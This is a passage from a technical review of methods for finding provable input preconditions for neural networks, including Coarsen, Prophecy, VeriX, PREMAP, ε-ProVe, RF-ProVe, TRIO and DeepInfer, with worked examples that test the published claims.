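The basic algorithm, Coarsen, frees neurons one at a time, like the greedy method for ACAS Xu, but it starts from the pattern of a whole class instead of the neuron states on one input. One pass is enough because freeing more neurons only enlarges the region, so a condition that was necessary early in the pass is still necessary at the end.

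One pass can still take days. The pattern for the digit 0 has 751 conditions, and Coarsen calls the verifier once for each, with a limit of five minutes per call. If a call runs out of time, Coarsen keeps the condition, so a faster verifier might lead to a shorter pattern.

The sampling variant, StochCoarsen, frees a random group of neurons in each call. If the proof succeeds, the whole group stays free. If it fails, the algorithm draws another group. The difficulty is choosing the group size. If s conditions are necessary and each condition is kept with probability θ, a draw keeps all s with probability θ^s. Setting θ = e^(-1/s) makes this probability 1/e, so about 37% of the calls succeed, and the expected number of calls grows in proportion to s log N, where N is the number of neurons.

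This is a large saving if only a few neurons matter, but on MNIST most of them do. With s = 480 and N = 751, the theoretical limit is about 9,000 calls, far more than Coarsen's 751. In practice StochCoarsen needed only 33 calls for the digit 0, so it must have freed much larger groups than the theory recommends. It also stopped at a longer pattern, with 532 conditions, and 33 calls are too few to establish that each of them is necessary.

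| Digit | Original pattern (δ = 0.99) | After Coarsen | After StochCoarsen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 751 neurons, covers 71.5% | 480 neurons, covers 98.8% (751 calls) | 532 neurons, covers 93.0% (33 calls) |
| 1 | 745 neurons, covers 70.1% | 491 neurons, covers 98.6% (745 calls) | 559 neurons, covers 93.7% (27 calls) |
| 4 | 712 neurons, covers 75.2% | 506 neurons, covers 97.5% (712 calls) | 562 neurons, covers 93.6% (25 calls) |

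The percentages are shares of the test images of each digit. If they are right, the patterns after Coarsen pass the coverage test almost perfectly, and a proof supports them. However, the starting coverage for the digit 1 is 70%, while the 2023 paper reported 84% for the same δ, and most of the figures printed for the other digits are copies of those for 0, 1 and 4. The 2024 paper also counts a pattern as verified if the guarantee holds either everywhere or only within a ball around a known image. It describes the goal as "global robustness", but does not say which of the two Marabou proved for each MNIST pattern.

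Test images also give little information about the region between them. Geng and colleagues could measure coverage by area for ACAS Xu, on a two-dimensional slice with the other inputs fixed. Balls around three reference points covered 4% of the area where the network outputs "weak left". A pattern learned from the whole area covered 26%, and coarsening raised this to 32%.

Such a measurement isn't possible in 784 dimensions, so for MNIST they estimate the volume. They choose a training image near the middle of the region, change one pixel at a time until the image leaves the region, and multiply the widths. The product is the volume of a box that may fit the region badly. For the triangle "a on, b off" in the small network, which has an area of 1, the same method gives 1 if it starts from (0, -0.5) and 1.8 if it starts from (0, -0.9).

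By this estimate, Coarsen makes the regions between a million and a billion times larger. Even if the estimate is accurate, that is a modest increase in 784 dimensions, where growing a box by 3% in every direction multiplies its volume by about ten billion.

For VGG-19, a much larger network that classifies photographs, they could prove nothing. They used a third method, which runs adversarial images (images altered to fool the network) through the network and keeps the conditions that these images violate. The resulting patterns covered between 23% and 41% of the test images in five classes and rejected every adversarial image in a later test. But the attacks in that test tried only to change the label, and an attacker who knew the pattern could also try to match it.

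### Threshold rules and their proofs in Prophecy

Prophecy, which Gopinath and colleagues demonstrated in April 2026 at ICSE, a major software engineering conference, keeps the older approach of fitting a decision tree to a single layer. Its conditions can also compare a neuron's value with a numerical threshold, which is more precise than on or off. Gopinath and colleagues apply it to an MNIST network whose last two layers have 32 and 10 neurons, and give these two rules among their examples:

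| | Rule for digit 2 | Rule for digit 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | 32 neurons | 10 neurons |
| Conditions | 15, on or off | 12 thresholds |
| Support in the training data | 917 | 4,332 |
| Precision on test images | 94.66% | 100% |
| Recall on test images | 18.44% | 78.18% |
| Rival digits excluded by the proof | 6 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Time for the proof | 20 minutes | 15 seconds |

The postcondition here is that the network correctly outputs the digit. Precision is the share of the images satisfying the rule that also meet the postcondition. Recall is the share of the images meeting the postcondition that also satisfy the rule, so it measures coverage on samples.

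The rule for 5 is much better on every measure but much less informative. The ten-neuron layer is the last one and has one neuron per digit, so its values are apparently the scores from which the network picks its answer. The rule requires neuron 5 to be above 2,202.6 and sets upper limits for the other nine neurons, and eight of those limits are below 2,202.6. This is close to the statement that the network outputs 5 when 5 has the highest score. The pattern "c on, d off" in the small network had the same problem.

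The rule for 2 comes from an earlier layer and is more informative, but it covers less than a fifth of the 2s, and about one test image in 19 is an exception. Marabou ruled out the digits 4 to 9 as outputs but timed out on 0, 1 and 3, so the rule is not yet a proved precondition for "the output is 2". A newer verifier might settle these three cases, since *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) reports that verifiers now scale far better.

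Even a successful proof establishes less than the rule. Prophecy tries up to three steps:

1. It collects the training images that satisfy the rule and records the smallest and largest value of every pixel and of every neuron in the layer. Marabou then checks the inputs that stay within all these ranges.
2. If the proof fails or runs out of time for some rival digit, Prophecy fixes the neurons of the layer at their values on one of the images and keeps the ranges for the pixels.
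3. If that fails too, it also fixes the pixels, so that a single image remains.

The ranges in the first step come from the data, so they may leave out much of the region that the rule describes. For example, if the sample (4, 3) is missing, the tree for the small network learns the faulty rule "a on". Within the ranges of the three samples that satisfy this rule, x1 is between 0 and 1, x2 is between -1 and 0, a is at least 1 and b is at most 1. The network predicts class 1 whenever a > 0.4b, which is true throughout these ranges, so the first step succeeds. It misses the counterexample (1, 0.75) because none of the three samples has a positive x2.

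Something similar may be true of the rule for 5. It allows the score for 9 to reach 2,664, which is more than the 2,202.6 it requires for 5, so the rule as written does not exclude a 9. The proof can still succeed if the ranges in the data are narrower than the thresholds. The ranges also restrict the pixels. If a pixel is black in every training image that satisfies the rule, it must also be black in the proved region, so the guarantee does not cover a new image with a speck of dust there. Gopinath and colleagues do not report the proof's coverage, meaning how many test images fall within the ranges.

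The third step always succeeds because it only confirms the network's answer on one known image. This ensures that the algorithm finishes, but the result is close to the empty precondition, which is correct for any network. Prophecy removes a rival digit from its list once Marabou has excluded it, so a final "proved" may mean that some rivals are impossible throughout the ranges and others only on a single image. In that case the full guarantee applies only to that image, so users need to know at which step the proof succeeded.

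Prophecy learned the rules from images that the network classified correctly, but Marabou checks only which digit the network outputs. No verifier can prove the other part of the postcondition, that the digit is correct, because that would require a formula for which images really show a 5. The software's documentation, *DNN Prophecy*, describes Prophecy as a research tool for understanding networks and notes that it cannot assess how accurate its rules are.

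Prophecy can also use its rules as a monitor, without proving them. It learns rules at several layers, some for inputs that the network classifies correctly and others for inputs that it misclassifies. For a new input, it counts how many rules of each kind apply and reports "correct" or "incorrect", whichever has more, or "uncertain" if they tie. This gives a guard a condition to check during operation, but the evidence for that condition is statistical.

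### Rules for a vision-language model

The largest model Gopinath and colleagues examined is CLIP, which was trained on pairs of images and texts and classifies an image by choosing the caption that fits it best. They took 400 pictures of cars and trucks that CLIP labelled correctly and 97 that it mislabelled. For each picture, they recorded the 263,168 values of one inner layer. Prophecy then took 81 seconds to learn rules for when CLIP is right and when it is wrong.

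The best rule for predicting a right answer consists of six thresholds. CLIP was right on all 277 training pictures that satisfy it, but on only 67% of the test pictures that do. The published percentages imply that CLIP was right on 100 of the 149 test pictures, which is also 67%, so the rule is no better than picking test pictures at random. The rule for predicting a wrong answer applies to 11 test pictures, and CLIP was wrong on only four of them, out of its 49 mistakes on the test set.

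The likely cause is that the decision tree had 263,168 values to choose from and only about 350 training pictures, so it could easily find a few thresholds that separate correct from incorrect outputs by coincidence. Gopinath and colleagues believe the rules "show potential", but they do not report a proof for any of them. The experiment shows that Prophecy can process a model of this size, but not that it can find a precondition for one.

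### Conditions on neurons and conditions on pixels

The conditions in the rule for digit 2 include "neuron 12 on" and "neuron 13 off". "Neuron 13 off" means that a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs is not positive. A program can check this quickly, but an engineer cannot judge how often it will be true on a rainy day. For the ACAS Xu network, Gopinath and colleagues could translate some patterns into ranges for the distance and the angles. For the digit images, a range for each of the 784 pixels would be no easier to understand than the neuron conditions.

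Another option is to find out what the neurons respond to. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) selects images on which a neuron has a consistently high value, hypothesizes a concept that they share, and tests that hypothesis. It aims to find the neurons that have a well-defined function and does not assume that they all do.

Even a good description would leave two difficulties. First, if "on" means that the network has detected a closed loop, "off" means only that it has not, which is true of many very different images. Second, the proof is about the neuron, so replacing "neuron 12 on" with "the image contains a closed loop" loses the guarantee unless the neuron is on for exactly those images.

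Shorter patterns are only a little easier to interpret. In the 2024 paper, Geng and colleagues argue that minimal patterns are easier to interpret, but the shortest MNIST pattern in the table still has 480 conditions, and they leave the meaning of individual neurons to future work. For VGG-19, they used Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that matter most for the label. The highlighted areas hardly changed when they masked the neurons outside the pattern. This is some evidence that the pattern includes the neurons that matter, but people still can't read the pattern as a requirement.

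*VeriX* (2022) explains the label of a single image by finding a set of pixels that is sufficient for it. If the pixels in this explanation keep their values, the others can all change by up to ε without changing the prediction. The method uses the same greedy search as before, with pixels in place of neurons, and runs each check in Marabou with a limit of 300 seconds.

The resulting explanation is a picture that anyone can inspect. For a "keep right" traffic sign, it is mainly the arrow, and for a speed limit sign it is the number 50. For "road work" and "no passing" signs, which show irregular dark shapes on white, the essential pixels are in the white background. An engineer can ask whether the network should rely on that background, which is more useful than asking whether a particular neuron should be off.

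As preconditions, however, these explanations are even narrower than balls. The chosen pixels must keep their exact values and the others must stay within ε of theirs, so the region lies inside the ball of radius ε around the image. A second photograph of the same sign would almost never satisfy the condition. If the verifier could prove the property on the entire ball, no pixels would need to stay fixed and the explanation would be empty. The method is useful when the ball contains a counterexample, because it then finds which pixels must stay fixed to exclude it.

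*Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) later presented VeriX+, which produces smaller explanations in less time, and *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) also aims to compute them faster. A safety argument for a car would still need a separate explanation for every image its camera might capture. An engineer can use the explanations to learn what a network relies on, but not to state in advance when it will be right.

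## Computing the input region backwards from the output: the vehicle-parking network

The region of inputs that a network assigns to one label can be drawn if the network has only two inputs, unlike the region of 784-pixel images that a network labels 5. Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska (2023) use a two-input network to explain their method in *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks*. Four parking lots fill the quarters of a square whose sides run from 0 to 2. A small network takes a vehicle's position (x1, x2), scores each lot and assigns the vehicle to the lot with the highest score. The goal is to find the positions that the network assigns to lot 1, the quarter where both coordinates are at most 1.

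The postcondition is that the score y1 is at least as high as y2, y3 and y4. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PREMAP*, a longer paper about a tool of that name, look for the restricted preimage:

```
{ x in C : f(x) in O }
```

Here f is the network, O is the set of wanted outputs and C is a box of allowed inputs, in this case the whole square. The box is needed because the network also scores positions far outside the car park, and the region it assigns to lot 1 may have infinite area. Coverage, which is a share of that area, would then be meaningless.

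For a network this small, a program can still compute the input region exactly. Matoba and Fleuret's method does this by cutting the square into pieces on which the network is linear, but it takes more than 50 minutes per lot on a parking network with 20 hidden neurons. PREMAP finds about 95% of the region in about one second.

### Replacing each neuron with straight lines

A ReLU neuron is awkward to work with because its graph has a bend at zero. Linear relaxation replaces the graph with two straight lines, one that never rises above it and one that never drops below it. If the neuron's weighted sum z stays between l and u, with l negative and u positive, the lines are:

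```
s·z  ≤  ReLU(z)  ≤  u(z - l)/(u - l)
```

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph. The slope s of the lower line can be anything from 0 to 1. A neuron that stays on or stays off over the whole range doesn't need these lines, because it is linear there.

In a network with a single neuron, y = 1 - ReLU(x), where x runs from -1 to 1, the postcondition y ≥ 0.75 holds exactly when x ≤ 0.25, an interval of length 1.25. The linear upper bound on ReLU(x) over this range is (x + 1)/2, so y is at least 1 - (x + 1)/2 = (1 - x)/2. This lower bound is at least 0.75 when x ≤ -0.5. The interval from -1 to -0.5 is therefore a correct precondition with a coverage of 0.5/1.25, or 40%. It needs no separate call to a verifier, because y satisfies the postcondition wherever its lower bound does.

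The lower line for the neuron gives an over-approximation, a region that contains the whole preimage, so every input outside it violates the postcondition. The line implies that y is at most 1 - s·x, where s is its slope. With a slope of 1, this bound reaches 0.75 only when x ≤ 0.25, which happens to be the exact answer. With a slope of 0, it rules out no inputs.

Splitting the range at zero removes the error. On the left half, the neuron is off and y is 1, so every input qualifies. On the right half, y is 1 - x, and inputs up to 0.25 qualify. The qualifying inputs from both halves form the exact preimage.

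### Working back through the layers

In a larger network, the calculation starts at the output and moves towards the inputs, choosing for each neuron the line that keeps the final bound valid. The small network from the first section shows how. Its inputs run from -1 to 1, and class 1 wins when c - d is positive:

```
c - d  ≥  (0.5a - 0.2b) - (1 - 0.5a + 0.1b)/6
       =  (3.5a - 1.3b - 1)/6
       ≥  (2.85x1 - 4.15x2 - 2.3)/6
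```

The first step replaces c with its lower line, which has slope 1, and d with its upper line, since the input to d lies between -1 and 0.2. The result has a positive coefficient on a and a negative one on b, so the last step uses the lower line for a, which is x1 - x2, and the upper line for b, which is 1 + (x1 + x2)/2.

The final expression is positive on a triangle in the bottom right corner of the square, which covers 54% of the class 1 region. The activation pattern "a on, b off" covered a different triangle, 58% of the region. The new triangle includes the sensor reading (0.9, -0.1), where b is on, but leaves out (0.1, -0.1), so it still cannot discharge the assumption that x1 is positive and x2 negative.

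The size of the region depends on the choice of slopes. If the lower line for a had slope 0, the final expression would be negative on the entire square and the region would be empty. PREMAP therefore samples points across the input box and adjusts the slopes step by step so that the region contains more of them.

For the parking network, lot 1 has three rivals, so the method produces three inequalities. Two of them are:

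```
-4.12x1 + x2 + 2.98 ≥ 0     (lot 1 beats lot 2)
 0.33x1 - x2 + 0.63 ≥ 0     (lot 1 beats lot 3)
```

The position (0.9, 0.1) is well inside lot 1 but fails the first inequality, and (0.1, 0.9) fails the second. These two inequalities alone reduce the certified region to about 64% of the lot, and the comparison with lot 4 can only reduce it further. The outer bound from the same calculation has an area of about 1.4, compared with 1 for the lot.

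### Splitting until the region is large enough

A region of this kind, with flat sides and a finite size, is a polytope. It is convex, like the regions of the closed activation patterns for ACAS Xu, and a single one rarely fits the preimage well. PREMAP improves the fit as follows:

1. Compute a polytope for the whole input box.
2. Use sample points to estimate, for each piece of the box, how much of the preimage its polytope misses. Choose the piece with the largest gap.
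3. Cut that piece in two and compute a new polytope for each half.
4. Repeat until the estimated volume of all the polytopes reaches a target share of the estimated volume of the preimage, or until the number of rounds reaches a limit.

The result is a union of polytopes that don't overlap, so their volumes can be added. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with fixed rules for the slopes, a cut never reduces the total volume, because neurons vary over smaller ranges in each half and the lines fit them more closely. A user can stop the program at any time and keep a correct, though smaller, precondition.

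PREMAP can cut a piece at the midpoint of one input, or at the point where a chosen neuron switches on. In the one-neuron example these are the same cut. With few inputs, cutting the inputs works better, because a single cut can settle many neurons. On a narrow range of one eight-input task, cutting the inputs covered 94.5% of the preimage with two polytopes, while cutting at neurons took 226 polytopes to cover 75%. On images, the program has to cut at neurons, because halving each of 784 pixels just once would create 2^784 pieces.

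The method uses sampling to guide the search and estimate coverage, but it proves each polytope safe without relying on samples. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, which introduces the 2025 successor PREMAP2, adds confidence intervals for the coverage estimates. With 2,000 samples per piece, most of the intervals were less than one percentage point wide.

Dividing the volume of the inner region by that of the outer region can give a guaranteed minimum for the coverage without sampling, because the true preimage is never larger than the outer region. For the parking lots, PREMAP's inner regions average 94.5% of the estimated preimage and its outer regions 108.1%, which would guarantee coverage of at least 87%. Proving this would require computing the volumes exactly, which is easy in two dimensions but takes a lot of computation in many.

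### Coverage and cost on control tasks

Both versions of the tool ran on the parking task and on several controllers. In the table, PREMAP cuts the inputs and PREMAP2 cuts at neurons. VCAS is a family of nine small networks for vertical collision avoidance between aircraft. The Cartpole controller balances a pole on a moving cart, and the Dubinsrejoin controller steers an aircraft back to its place beside a leader. The target coverage was 90% for parking and VCAS and 75% for the others.

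| Task | Inputs | PREMAP | PREMAP2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 2 | 4 polytopes, 94.5%, 1.1 s | 4 pieces, 100%, 0.2 s |
| VCAS | 4 | 15 polytopes, 90.8%, 11 s | 7 pieces, 96.4%, 0.8 s |
| Cartpole | 4 | 66 polytopes, 75.5%, 31 s | 16 pieces, 77.6%, 21 s |
| Dubinsrejoin | 8 | 211 polytopes, 75.1%, 183 s | 1,421 pieces, 46.5%, 596 s |

The two sets of times come from different computers, so small differences mean little. PREMAP2 does better on the first three tasks but falls well short on Dubinsrejoin, where it reached its ten-minute limit. In the paper's own comparison, PREMAP2 is ahead on every task because the older tool also had to cut at neurons. Cutting the inputs is still worth trying for a low-dimensional controller.

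The computation required also depends on the size of the input box. When Zhang and colleagues doubled and then tripled the range of one Dubinsrejoin input, the number of polytopes rose from 211 to 409 and then 677. The boxes in these experiments cover only part of each system's operating range, and a precondition for the whole range would need many more polytopes.

PREMAP2 also lets users attach weights to the inputs, so that likely or dangerous situations count more towards coverage and the program refines the parts of the box containing them first. The weights change only the coverage measurement and the search. If most of the weight falls on a tiny part of the box, the program needs a very large number of samples to estimate anything.

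### Images again

The same method runs on image classifiers, but only close to a known image. Zhang and colleagues took an MNIST image and let every pixel change by up to ε. At ε = 0.06, two polytopes covered all the allowed images. At 0.09, the program needed 563 polytopes and six minutes to cover 75% of them. In another test, only a square patch in the middle of the image could change, but its pixels could take any value. One polytope was enough for a 3 by 3 pixel patch, but 678 polytopes covered only 43% of the allowed images for a 4 by 4 patch.

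PREMAP2 handles patches better than the older tool: in tests on photographs of traffic signs with a convolutional network, the usual type for images, it reached 90% coverage within ten minutes in 70% of cases, compared with 36%. The patches measured between 3 by 3 and 6 by 6 pixels, so at most 108 of the 3,072 input values could vary, and the rest were fixed at their values in one photograph. Each precondition applies only to that photograph with a patch on it, so the coverage problem from the previous section remains.

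Within such a small region, the polytopes give an engineer more information than a verifier's yes or no. In one MNIST case with ε = 0.04, a leading verifier gave no answer after more than four minutes, but PREMAP found two polytopes that contained every sampled point in three seconds. In a Cartpole case, the verifier found a counterexample, and PREMAP identified two polytopes covering 94.9% of the inputs for which the controller chooses the right action.

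### Why a complete list is out of reach

None of these tools is guaranteed to reach a given coverage in a reasonable time. The volumes in a complete list of non-overlapping safe regions would add up to the total safe volume, so making the list is at least as hard as measuring that total.

Measuring is hard because a ReLU network can evaluate a logical formula. With 0 as false and 1 as true, ReLU(x1 + x2 - 1) computes "x1 and x2", 1 - ReLU(1 - x1 - x2) computes "x1 or x2", and 1 - x1 computes "not x1". Counting the inputs on which such a network outputs 1 therefore means counting the ways to make the formula true, which is a standard #P-hard problem.

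Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, conclude that listing all the safe regions is also #P-hard. They add that unless P = NP (every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve), no efficient deterministic algorithm can guarantee even an estimate of the safe volume within a constant factor. These results concern the worst case, which the parking network clearly is not, but they explain why PREMAP limits the number of rounds.

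### Allowing a small share of unsafe inputs

Randomised methods avoid this obstacle by giving up certainty. ε-ProVe, the method in the 2023 paper, draws random inputs from a box and runs the network on them. It lists the box as safe if all the outputs are good and as unsafe if all are bad. Otherwise it cuts the box in half and repeats the test on each half, down to a minimum size ε.

A box that passes may still contain unsafe inputs that the sample missed. If more than 0.5% of a box is unsafe, the chance that n random inputs all miss the unsafe part is less than 0.995^n. With 3,250 inputs per box, Marzari and colleagues can state with 99.9% confidence that at most 0.5% of each box is unsafe. This confidence holds for all the boxes at once if there are no more than 10,000.

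ε-ProVe is much faster than an exact count. On a network with two inputs, it took 0.4 seconds to find boxes that fill 78.5% of the input square. The exact count took almost four hours and gave a safe share of 79.1%. On one ACAS Xu property, with five inputs, ε-ProVe returned 2,462 boxes in 27 seconds.

Long lists like this are hard to use. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2026) presents RF-ProVe, a method intended to shorten them. It is based on random forests, which are collections of decision trees that each learn from a different random selection of the data. RF-ProVe labels 20,000 random input points by running the network on them, then fits many trees, each at most five levels deep. It collects the leaves that contain only good samples, instead of combining the trees' predictions by vote as an ordinary random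 forest does. Each leaf is a box because every test on the way to it compares a single input variable with a threshold.

A leaf may look pure only because few samples fell into it. RF-ProVe therefore draws 1,379 new inputs from each candidate box and discards the box if a single one is bad. This step makes a large difference: without it, 3.4% of the volume returned for Dubinsrejoin was unsafe, compared with 0.3% with it. On the widest of the Dubinsrejoin ranges, with a target of 90%, the methods compare as follows:

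| Method | Regions | Coverage | Unsafe share | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PREMAP | 1,002 polytopes | 78.7% | 0 | 656 s |
| ε-ProVe | 4,929 boxes | 85.0% | 0.3% | 260 s |
| RF-ProVe | 136 boxes | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 s |

RF-ProVe has the shortest list and the highest coverage, but its guarantee is weaker than it looks. Marzari and colleagues state 99.9% confidence for the whole set of boxes, but the number of new samples comes from a formula for a single box. If the trees produce 1,000 boxes that are all slightly too impure, about one will probably pass by chance. RF-ProVe also accepts a box without new samples if it already contains 1,379 good training samples, even though the tree fitted the box's edges to those same samples. Both problems could easily be fixed by always drawing new samples, and drawing about as many as ε-ProVe does, which is a little over twice the present number.

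Even a perfect statement of this kind would not be a strict precondition, since it allows one input in 200, by volume, to be bad. RF-ProVe may be more useful for proposing boxes for a verifier to check, as decision trees propose activation patterns. Verifying 136 boxes is a modest task, and a counterexample would show where to trim a box.

### Choosing a model with a known preimage

All the methods so far take the network as given. Hess and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Representation Learning for Exact Preimages*, replace it with TRIO, a model whose preimages are easy to write down. TRIO has a set of centres in the input space. For each centre, it computes a distance to the input, passes the distance through an increasing function, which may itself be a neural network, and adds a constant. The output is the smallest of the results.

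Suppose the model has one input and is F(x) = min(|x|, 1 + |x - 5|), with the postcondition F(x) ≤ 2. The first term is at most 2 when x is between -2 and 2, and the second when x is between 4 and 6, so the preimage is exactly these two intervals. With more inputs, each interval becomes an ellipsoid (a stretched ball), and there are never more ellipsoids than centres. Each increasing function, however complicated, affects the preimage only through the size of its ellipsoid.

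The preimage is exact for the model, which may differ from the system it imitates. Hess and Feuerriegel prove that, for any continuous function on a bounded region and any chosen error ε, some TRIO model stays within ε of the function. If a trained model were that close everywhere, an engineer could require F(x) ≤ 2 - ε and be sure the true value is at most 2. But ordinary training does not reveal the largest error, so the safety argument would need a separate proof that the error stays within ε. TRIO also handles only postconditions that require a single number to be at most g, and it does not apply to a network that is already in service.

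### Using the regions in a safety argument

PREMAP's polytopes for the parking network are easy to read because anyone can plot them on a map of the car park. An engineer who knows where vehicles will arrive can see whether those places lie inside the region.

With more inputs, the result is a long list of inequalities. The postcondition for Dubinsrejoin compares six pairs of scores, so 677 polytopes involve 4,062 inequalities, not counting the limits of the pieces. Each inequality combines up to eight inputs. The 563 polytopes around one MNIST image contain about four million coefficients. RF-ProVe's boxes are easier to read because they give a separate range for each input, such as a distance or a speed, although 136 boxes are still a lot to review. Marzari and colleagues left out image data because ranges for pixels would not be meaningful in the same way.

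Even if nobody reads the list of polytopes, a program can use it, and it is more useful before the system goes into service than at run time. If another component guarantees that its readings stay within a certain box, a program can discharge the assumption by testing whether the polytopes contain that box. A polytope is convex, so it contains the whole box if it contains the corners, and a box that extends over several polytopes can be cut along their edges. At run time, a program could check whether an input lies in one of the polytopes, but this adds little here because running the network already shows which lot it chooses. The test before service works for positions, speeds and angles, because a component's designers can state limits for them. For a camera, they would have to state limits on the pixels.

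## Data preconditions for tabular classifiers: diabetes, credit, housing and bank data

In tabular data, each row is one case, such as a patient, and each column is a named feature, such as blood glucose or age. A precondition that sets a limit on each feature is easy to read, and the data sets discussed here have only 8 to 28 features.

Ahmed, Gao and Rajan (2024), in *Inferring Data Preconditions from Deep Learning Models for Trustworthy Prediction in Deployment*, present DeepInfer, a tool that infers limits on a network's inputs. They tested it on 29 small networks that each answer a yes-or-no question about diabetes, credit risk, house prices or a bank customer's response to an offer. They call the limits weakest preconditions, in Dijkstra's sense, but the limits do not meet that definition. They also use the limits to judge whether individual predictions are correct, though the evidence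 that this works is weak.

### Passing a condition back through the layers

A typical network of this kind outputs one number between 0 and 1, its score for "yes". DeepInfer starts from the postcondition that this score is at least 0.95. Ahmed and colleagues call this postcondition a "prediction interval", although the term normally means a range that should contain a future value with a stated probability.

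The last layer computes a weighted sum, and the sigmoid function maps it to a score between 0 and 1. The sigmoid always increases, so the score is at least 0.95 exactly when the weighted sum is at least ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.94.

DeepInfer then has to turn a limit on the weighted sum into limits on the numbers that go into it. For a layer with weights W and bias b (a constant added to the sum), the rule is:

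```
W·x + b ≥ n   becomes   x ≥ γ·n - b,   where γ = (WᵀW)⁻¹Wᵀ
```

The matrix γ is a least-squares inverse of W, used to solve W·x = n as closely as possible when no exact solution exists. Multiplying n by γ gives one limit for each input of the layer. These limits become the postcondition of the previous layer, and the process repeats until every feature has a limit.

### Why the result is not a weakest precondition

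The problem already appears in a one-layer network with two inputs, y = x1 - x2, and the postcondition y ≥ 1. The least-squares inverse of the weights (1, -1) is (0.5, -0.5), so the rule gives x1 ≥ 0.5 and x2 ≥ -0.5.

The point (0.5, 5) meets both limits, but y is -4.5 there. The point (0, -2) violates both limits, but y is 2. The condition is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for the postcondition, and a weakest precondition has to be both.

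The main fault is that the rule keeps the "at least" sign for x2, although raising x2 lowers y. With the sign reversed, the condition would be x1 ≥ 0.5 and x2 ≤ -0.5, which guarantees that y is at least 1. It would still leave out (0, -2), because separate limits on x1 and x2 describe a region with horizontal and vertical edges, while the exact region is everything on one side of a sloping line. PREMAP, from the previous section, keeps such sloping lines and accounts for the sign of each weight.

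The printed rule also wrongly subtracts the bias after applying the inverse instead of before. For y = 2x + 4 and the postcondition y ≥ 10, the right answer is x ≥ 3, but the rule gives x ≥ 10/2 - 4, or x ≥ 1, and at x = 1 the output is only 6. Another problem is that WᵀW has no inverse when a layer has more inputs than outputs, as is the case for x1 - x2 and for two of the three layers in Ahmed and colleagues' example network. The values (0.5, -0.5) come from the pseudoinverse, the usual substitute.

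The program may handle the bias and the inverse differently from the printed rule, but this would not affect the two-input example, which has no bias and already uses the pseudoinverse. How the program handles comparison signs matters more. The replication study *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues, 2024) lists a single comparison sign, "≥", in its settings for the whole DeepInfer run, which suggests that the program, like the printed rule, does not reverse signs for negative weights.

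### From limits to a verdict

DeepInfer does not simply accept an input that meets all the limits and reject the rest. It counts violations:

1. Take a validation set, a set of rows kept out of training, and count how many rows violate each feature's limit. The average of these counts over all features is the threshold V.
2. For new data, count the violations of each feature's limit again. M is the number of features whose count is at most V, and L is the number of features whose count is above V.
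3. Apply a small decision tree that Ahmed and colleagues designed by hand. The verdict is "correct" if L is zero or if L < V < M, "incorrect" if M < V < L, and "uncertain" if all three are equal.

Even if the limits were a correct precondition, this procedure would lose the guarantee, because it can give the verdict "correct" to an input that violates some of them.

The algorithm as printed also cannot produce the published results. V counts violations over a whole validation set, but a new patient is a single row and can violate each limit at most once. For the first diabetes network, the test data contain 192 violations across eight features, an average of 24 per feature. A single patient could not exceed a threshold anywhere near that, so L would always be zero and every verdict would be "correct". Ahmed and colleagues nevertheless report 43 "incorrect" and 2 "uncertain" verdicts for this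 network, so the program must do something the printed algorithm leaves out.

### A stated property and a true prediction

The postcondition, "the score is at least 0.95", depends only on the network's score. It holds if the network wrongly gives a healthy patient a score of 0.97, and a correct score of 0.02 for the same patient would violate it. Even the exact weakest precondition would therefore describe only the inputs that get a confident "yes", whether or not that answer is correct.

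DeepInfer is meant to answer the second question. A summary from the researchers' laboratory, *inferring data preconditions for deep learning* (2024), describes the preconditions as conditions an input should meet "for the model's prediction to be relied on".

There may be no condition on the inputs that guarantees a correct prediction. Two patients can have the same eight measurements even though only one of them has diabetes. The network must give both the same prediction, so it is wrong about one of them, and any precondition that these measurements satisfy also covers that wrong prediction. In that case, evidence of correctness has to come from collecting cases with known outcomes and measuring how often the network is right when the condition holds.

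### The published results

Ahmed and colleagues report a correlation of 0.88 between violations and wrong predictions, and 0.98 between satisfied limits and right predictions. These correlations compare total counts for whole networks, so they depend heavily on the size of the test sets. Each diabetes network is tested on 153 rows with 8 features, while each bank network is tested on 2,116 rows with 28 features. The bank networks therefore have far more violations, satisfied limits, right predictions and wrong predictions than the others.

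Comparing only networks that share a data set removes this effect. The published totals give the following correlations between violations and wrong predictions:

| Data set | Networks | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All four together | 29 | 0.89 |
| Diabetes | 4 | -0.73 |
| Housing | 4 | -0.90 |
| Bank | 12 | -0.38 |
| Credit | 9 | undefined, since every network makes 2 mistakes |

Within a data set, the correlation between satisfied limits and correct predictions equals the one between violations and mistakes, because each pair of counts adds up to a fixed total. The groups are too small to show that violations go with *fewer* mistakes, but the high overall correlations clearly come from the sizes of the data sets. For one housing network, all 292 test houses satisfied every limit, yet the network was wrong about 147 of them.

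The other main figures compare DeepInfer with SelfChecker, an older tool that checks the activity in a network's layers against their activity on training data. SelfChecker raises an alarm if most layers indicate a different class from the network's final prediction. For the more accurate networks, Ahmed and colleagues report a recall of 0.98 for DeepInfer and 0.59 for SelfChecker, where recall is the share of the network's correct predictions that the tool labels correct. The F1 scores, which combine recall with precision (the share of predictions labeled correct that are correct), are 0.84 for DeepInfer and 0.52 for SelfChecker.

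A tool that labeled every prediction correct would have a recall of 1. On the first diabetes network, which classifies 119 of the 153 patients correctly, the tool's F1 score would be 0.875. DeepInfer scores 0.874 and detects one of the network's 34 mistakes. Across all four diabetes networks, it detects one of 185 mistakes. For a safety monitor, the share of mistakes detected matters much more than recall on correct predictions.

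SelfChecker's low scores are not very informative either, because the tool was designed for image classifiers with a different kind of output layer. It crashed on five of the 29 networks and never gave a positive verdict on 15 others.

Ahmed and colleagues also report an average overhead of 0.22 seconds, but this number is actually the running time divided by the network's training time. The average running time ranged from 0.66 seconds for the diabetes test set to 3.46 seconds for the bank test set. The latter is less than two milliseconds per customer, so DeepInfer would be fast enough to use as a monitor.

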